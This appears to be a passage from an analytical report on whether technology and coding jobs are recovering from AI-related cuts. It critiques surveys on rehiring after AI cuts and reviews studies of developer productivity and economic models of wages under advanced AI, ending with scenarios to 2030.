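Technology companies have fared worse. The broad information sector was still losing jobs in the year to November 2026, while software job postings were well above their low. Burleigh reported in May that the sector's layoff rate had doubled in a year to 2.4 per cent, the sharpest increase of any industry.

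Young developers have done worst. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20 per cent fall in their employment alongside the 15 per cent rise in listings, although the two changes may not cover the same months. ADP payroll records, which SIEPR charts up to 2026, also show young developers still doing worse than older ones. The chart follows a fixed group of firms over five years, so it leaves out recent start-ups. If new AI companies are hiring many graduates, the true decline is smaller than the chart suggests.

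Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up from 4.0 per cent three years earlier. The figure covers all subjects, so it is only a rough guide to computing graduates, and it leaves out anyone who has settled for a job that doesn't need a degree.

Unemployment data don't clearly show an effect from AI, however. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. These groups include people of all ages, so steady employment among experienced workers could hide higher unemployment among beginners.

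Actual hires of developers are harder to check because the government's monthly survey counts hires by industry, not occupation.

Hiring plans are a poor substitute for data on actual hiring. Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of technology hiring managers surveyed in April 2026 said they would increase permanent hiring in the second half of the year. The survey counts managers, so a plan for one extra hire counts as much as a plan for a hundred. Robert Half also makes its money from filling vacancies. The technology sector was still shrinking late in the year.

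### Companies that went back on AI cuts

In 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank cancelled a plan to replace 45 customer service jobs with AI and called the plan an "error", according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026).

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had relied heavily on an AI chatbot for customer service, began recruiting people again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted to Bloomberg that the company had gone too far. But Hong (2026) reports in *‘AI rebounding’* that a spokesperson told Fortune Klarna was directly hiring only a "small number" of highly skilled staff and needed people for complex and sensitive cases. The chatbot still handles the simpler questions, so most of the old work hasn't gone back to people.

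The most widely cited case, Ford's 350 engineers, is often misreported. Ford hired them over three years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. Hong writes that Ford hired and promoted them after AI quality-control tools had performed badly, but dates this to June 2026, which is when Ford talked about it. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* explains that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. They were to train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. None of these accounts says that Ford had laid off 350 engineers because of AI. Ford told the Associated Press that AI and its engineers' expertise together made "a powerful combination", so it was not giving up on the technology.

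Nobody knows how common such reversals are (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*). A company that has promised investors savings from AI has good reason to rehire quietly, so the public cases are probably an undercount. None of the three cases proves much about programmers, because two concern customer service and Ford's engineers worked on vehicle quality.

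### Why "19 per cent were asked back" does not mean that 19 per cent of jobs returned

In October 2026 SHL, which sells tests for assessing job applicants and staff, published a survey about "AI rebounding". The research firm Propeller Insights conducted it online in June and July, questioning 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post with the fullest account of the method, reports that 19 per cent of the Americans and 13 per cent of the British said their employer had laid them off or replaced them with AI and later asked them back. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the figure was 24 per cent.

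SHL's figure of nearly 20 per cent is a share of all the Americans in the survey, about 197 out of 1,029. Fortune's headline on Hong's article instead presents it as the share of American workers "replaced by AI" who are being asked back. Calculating how often employers reverse a cut would require dividing the 197 by the number of respondents whom AI had replaced. If that number were 250, for example, employers would have asked most of them back.

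SHL defines rebounding as going back to the same job, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), but the survey's 19 per cent also includes people who were invited back and declined. Half of the workers concerned wanted a substantial pay rise before they would return, and 8 per cent would refuse on any terms. The sample excludes people who lost a job to AI and were still out of work.

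The 19 per cent figure is hard to believe. The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, so 19 per cent would be about 30 million, while Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI. Counts based on official reasons miss many cases, but surely not more than 99 per cent of them. Some respondents may have meant that AI had taken over part of their work, or that they had temporarily moved to another post. Others may have answered carelessly, as people in online surveys sometimes do. The survey's 5 per cent margin of error does not account for either kind of mistake.

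### What hiring managers reported

Hong reports on a Robert Half survey in which 32 per cent of American hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI said they later had to restore the same or similar roles. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) puts the overall figure at about 29 per cent, with 32 per cent in technology and 44 per cent in finance. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* gives 34 per cent for Canada, from a survey of 1,365 managers.

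Robert Half's pages describe the American result in two incompatible ways. *Navigating the AI era* reports that three in ten of the employers that had eliminated positions after adopting AI later restored jobs, while *The AI hiring paradox* reports three in ten of all employers. If half of all employers had made such cuts, the first version would mean that 15 per cent of all employers had restored jobs, rather than 30 per cent.

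Even the narrower version doesn't show what share of the jobs came back. If 100 managers cut ten jobs each and 32 of them restored one, 32 of the 1,000 jobs would return, or about 3 per cent. If those 32 managers restored all ten, 32 per cent would return. The headline figure would be the same in both cases. A staffing company also benefits when employers believe they need more people.

Personnel records give a more reliable figure, though it isn't specific to AI. Visier, which sells workforce software, analysed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3 per cent of laid-off staff eventually returned to the same employer. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reported that the rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent rise that Visier could not explain. The rate may have gone up since, as the data predate most of the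 AI cuts of 2026, but it would have to rise about sixfold for a third of laid-off workers to return.

Returning employees were already common for other reasons. They made up nearly two-thirds of new hires in the information sector in March 2025, twice the share of a year earlier, according to ADP Research's *Boomerang hiring makes a comeback* (2025). Those payroll figures include people who had resigned, and may include film crews, who come and go with each production. The share can also double without more people returning, if firms hire fewer newcomers. If a firm rehires 30 former employees and hires 70 newcomers one year, returning employees are 30 per cent of its hires. If it rehires 30 again the next year but hires only 15 newcomers, they are two-thirds.

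Consultants' forecasts of rehiring add little evidence on whether technology hiring has recovered. TechSpot reports that Forrester expected companies to reverse about half of AI layoffs, and that Gartner expected half of the businesses that had cut customer service jobs to refill them under new job titles by 2027. When Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20 per cent had reduced their staff while adopting AI.

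### Corrected mistakes, changed jobs and real growth

A company can rehire because it cut too deeply, because it now needs different skills, or because it has more business. Only more business can raise employment above its previous level. In a hypothetical case, a firm with 100 support jobs adopts AI and cuts 40 of them.

| What the firm does next | Total staff | Original staff |
|---|---|---|
| Finds that the AI makes too many mistakes and takes back 10 people | 70 | 70 |
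| Hires 10 engineers to supervise the AI | 70 | 60 |
| Doubles its sales and hires 60 newcomers | 120 | 60 |

The first two rows have the same job count, but laid-off workers benefit only in the first. In the third, employment is higher than ever, but none of the 40 people laid off has returned.

Among American managers in Robert Half's survey who had restored roles, 40 per cent said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace, and 38 per cent said AI needed more supervision than expected. But 39 per cent mentioned higher business demand, which would have created vacancies even if the AI had worked perfectly. Managers could give several reasons, so the results don't show how many jobs were restored for each one.

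Many of the restored jobs probably differ from the ones that were cut. Deborah Bottineau of Robert Half advised employers to "rethink the role, not just repost it", and said that many positions were returning with more emphasis on AI skills, according to HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*. The software rebound resembles hiring for changed roles more than a return of the old jobs, because so much of it is in senior and AI roles. There may also be real growth, since coding employment is still rising.

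### The four tests of recovery in late 2026

| Test | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Job count | Coding occupations pass; the technology industry fails |
| Trend | Fails |
| Same work, same place | Fails for junior coding jobs; unclear for places |
| Same people | Unknown for most, and few have returned to their old employer |

The number of jobs in coding occupations kept growing, though more slowly, so it had little to recover from. Employment in the technology industry was still below its 2022 peak in July 2026 and has fallen further since.

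Slower growth also means coding employment must be below its earlier trend. That trend is too high a benchmark because it includes the 2021 hiring spree, but job postings remain far below even their level before the spree.

On the third test, the evidence is clearer about the kinds of jobs than about where they are. Employers want more senior developers and people with AI skills, and entry-level coding jobs have not returned to their 2021 numbers. There is little evidence on whether vacancies are returning to the cities that lost jobs. A Robert Half survey found more managers planning to hire in Denver than in San Francisco or Seattle, but it covered all kinds of work.

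The largest gap in the evidence is what happened to the people laid off since 2022. Most laid-off workers look for a job elsewhere, so Visier's 5.3 per cent doesn't mean that the other 94.7 per cent failed to recover. The official survey of displaced workers misses many of those laid off because of its three-year rule, and it doesn't count graduates who never got a first programming job.

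## Are past recoveries a guide to what follows AI?

Past recoveries are a weak guide to what follows AI, because none of the earlier slumps in technical hiring began with machines taking over the work. By 2026, developers who adopted AI tools recorded nearly three times as much coding activity, but they released only about 30 per cent more software, and use of new apps had not risen. Whether demand for technical workers recovers depends largely on how much of the remaining work, and of any new work, AI can also do, and economists disagree about that.

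The historical argument for expecting hiring to recover is that demand for technical workers has come back after each slump since 1970, that customers want more software when it gets cheaper, and that new technology creates new kinds of work. Once AI can program, hiring will follow the same pattern only if software sales grow enough or enough of the new work goes to people.

### Recoveries from a different kind of slump

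The earlier slumps came mostly from spending cuts or an excess of graduates. Employers hired again once spending recovered or the glut cleared, because they still needed people to do the work. Those recoveries are relevant to the part of the current slump that came from interest rates and over-hiring, but they are poor evidence about what employers do when they can get the same code for less money.

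However, job losses from a spending slump are hard to separate from those caused by automation. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. If so, some earlier slumps also included job losses from automation. This is hardly reassuring, because the routine jobs that Jaimovich and Siu studied did not come back after recent recessions.

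The long decline in computer programming jobs is a closer precedent for AI than any of the slumps, because better tools may have caused part of it. Developer jobs grew by more than programming jobs fell, but developers design software as well as code it, so the precedent is encouraging only if AI leaves enough of the design work to people.

### How much five recoveries prove

Technical employment has recovered from about five slumps since 1970, on a generous count. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of another recovery. It assumes no prior knowledge of the odds and puts the chance of another success, after n successes in a row, at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Five independent recoveries would make a sixth about 86 per cent likely. If the five count as only one piece of evidence, the chance is about 67 per cent.

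The past recoveries were certainly not independent of one another. Computers kept getting cheaper throughout, and businesses kept finding uses for them, so the same long expansion helped the industry out of every slump. Each cycle also influenced the next, because students avoided the field when there were too many workers and entered it when there were too few.

The calculation also assumes that AI will affect hiring as past technology slumps did. If AI is more like the machines that took over an occupation's main task, the relevant cases include telephone operators, whose jobs did not return for the young women who would have held them, and weavers, whose numbers grew for decades before they fell.

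### Does cheaper code lead to more software?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes, and a release is a finished version.

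| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All AI tools together, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because each stage needs human effort as well as code. In their model, the gain at one stage depends on the gain at the stage before:

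gain at this stage = (θ × A^r + 1 − θ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here A is the factor by which output rose at the previous stage, θ is how strongly this stage depends on that output, and σ is how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human effort. The formula fits the autocomplete results best when θ is 0.75 and σ is 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If code became unlimited, A^r would be zero, and output at the next stage would rise by a factor of 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. After all five later stages, releases would rise by only about 9 per cent.

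The agents have already passed that ceiling because they help with later stages as well as with writing code. So human work still limits output, but the limit shifts as the tools improve.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not increase either.

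#### What this means for the elasticity of demand

These results don't show that demand for software is inelastic, because Demirer and colleagues did not measure prices. Many apps were already free. Paid software may have become only slightly cheaper if people still do the expensive stages, and sales would then barely change even if demand were elastic. The 0.25 in the model is a different elasticity, which measures how well code substitutes for human effort.

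The app stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which accounts for much of the demand for developers. And coding agents had been widely available for barely a year, which gave users little time to discover new products.

The results are evidence against the idea that more code automatically means more software that people want. In consumer apps, the constraint may be users' limited time.

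The small rise in releases also has an upside for developers, because a smaller productivity gain limits job losses when demand responds weakly to lower prices. Suppose labour is the only cost, prices fall in line with it, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5. If productivity in finished software rose by 180 per cent, the industry would need about 40 per cent fewer people, compared with about 12 per cent fewer if it rose by 30 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, employment would grow in both cases, but by much less with the smaller productivity gain.

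#### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells software to other businesses, a part of the market that the app stores don't cover. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The extra pull requests were larger than before and more often added features or fixed bugs, and the share that developers had to undo did not rise.

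AI probably did not cause the whole doubling. He and colleagues estimated a rise of about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, growing to about 50 per cent as their use accumulated, compared with co-workers whose AI use had not changed. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Even there, the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in old systems.

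In the study, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment, and automated review soon covered more of them than people did. The company got round much of the human bottleneck by checking less closely and letting software do more of the checking, which may cause problems that take longer to appear. Doubling the number of pull requests does not necessarily double sales, and the study does not show whether the company needed more developers or fewer.

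### When AI can do the new work too

Past experience supports the hope that new work will appear. Farming's share of American employment fell from 35 per cent in 1900 to about 1 per cent in 2022, and David Autor, quoted in Quartz, observes that most of today's jobs are not leftovers from occupations that escaped automation.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) object that new jobs mostly recombine old elementary tasks. A prompt engineer, for instance, decides what output is needed, writes a request, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People could do all of these tasks long before the job existed. If AI can do them too, it can do the new job as soon as it appears.

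In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them, and progress steadily brings harder tasks within reach. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay above a floor, as long as

capital ÷ labour > automated share of tasks ÷ (1 − automated share)

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Capital needed per unit of labour |
|---|---|
| 61% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
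| 100% | No amount is enough |

The simulations start with 61 per cent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. With no further investment, wages would fall to their minimum once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks. Investment raises that threshold, so the effect on wages depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

In one simulation, AI can do every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three years and never recover. In another, AI rapidly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make workers scarce again. This recovery is possible only because AI still cannot do some tasks. The basic model assumes that everyone works, so a fall in demand for labor lowers wages but never causes unemployment.

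#### Pay limited by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. AI then takes on all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy. People may still do some of it, and they may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, to themselves. In the long run,

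highest possible pay = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

If AI could do everything a developer does for $40,000 of computing a year, no employer would pay the developer more than that, however valuable the software. Total pay would stop growing with the economy. If output grew tenfold while total pay stayed the same, workers' share of income would fall from 60 to 6 per cent.

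Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's view that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. This is less comforting than it sounds, because in his model people keep such work by doing it for less than the computing would cost.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a separate economy and produce as they used to. This can be reconciled with Korinek and Suh's result because the two models use different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage floor is what people could produce without machines, which is far below what they earn while their labour is scarce. Total pay could therefore be higher than in a world without computers and still be lower than today.

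A higher total also wouldn't protect every occupation. Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if automation is held back by a shortage of computing power, but expects pay for a skill to drop suddenly, once AI can do the last task that needed it, if automation is held back by a lack of better algorithms.

### Reasons people could stay in demand

In their reply to Restrepo, *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian doubt that workers starting from today's partly automated economy would gain. But they also give reasons why people might keep their work for longer. Customers want some things, such as sport, because people do them, and AI may remain too expensive for many tasks it can technically do. They cite an analysis of computer vision in which employing people stays worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

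Neither reason protects programmers much. Few customers care whether a person wrote their payroll software, and adoption has not been slow. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in less than two years.

A shortage of people to check AI's work is more relevant to software. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification will limit growth. This would keep experienced engineers in demand for as long as employers require a person to check the work.

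Other bottlenecks could hurt workers. Thompson and colleagues point out that rare minerals could limit growth even with AGI. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource to their model, the resource held back investment, and wages eventually fell to the floor even though machines could never do every task.

#### Which part of the job AI takes over

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers a way to predict what happens to an occupation that AI partly automates. It found that automating an occupation's simpler tasks raised wages and reduced employment, because the remaining work needed more expertise and fewer people could do it. Automating the expert tasks lowered wages and raised employment, because more people could do the job. The number of inventory clerks, for example, more than doubled after computers took over their most expert tasks, while their real wages fell by 13 per cent,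 according to MIT Sloan.

It isn't clear which of these patterns fits programming. If routine coding was the simple part of the job, there should be fewer, better-paid developers, which would match the fall in junior hiring. If coding was the expert part, people with little training could start making software, and developers' pay would fall. There are hints of this too, since managers had the largest percentage gains at the company He and colleagues studied. Autor and Thompson's more recent essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), says it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive, and includes the complete obsolescence of human labour among its scenarios.

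### What to look for by 2030

Applied to technology jobs, these views imply different patterns over the next few years.

| If this is right | Hiring | Pay | New job titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper software sells far more | Grows, including for juniors | Holds up or rises | Many, and each employs a growing number of people |
| AI takes the simpler tasks | Fewer recruits, mostly experienced | Rises relative to other jobs | Specialist roles that need more training |
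| AI takes the expert tasks | More recruits, including people without technical degrees | Falls relative to other jobs | Broad roles that need less training |
| Human checking is the bottleneck | Grows in review, testing and security | Rises most for people who can vouch for AI's work | Roles in verifying AI's output |
| AI can do the new tasks too | Falls for experienced staff as well, even while software output grows | Falls towards the cost of the computing | Some appear, but employ few people or soon vanish |

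The rebound in software postings since 2025 is inconclusive, because a shift towards senior jobs is consistent with several of these rows. Starting salaries will also be hard to interpret, since smaller graduating classes could raise them. Hiring and pay for experienced engineers would be more informative.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate a range of possible outcomes for American "cognitive" occupations, a group that covers management, professional, sales and office jobs. The paper comes from the research institute of Anthropic, an AI company.

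| By the start of 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario's 0.5 is close to the American record since 1987. The scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes and how widely employers use it, so the lack of new tasks explains only part of the extreme result. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also treat all cognitive jobs alike, but software developers could fare much worse or better than average.

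Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the small effects on national employment so far are consistent with both modest change and the first years of the extreme scenario.
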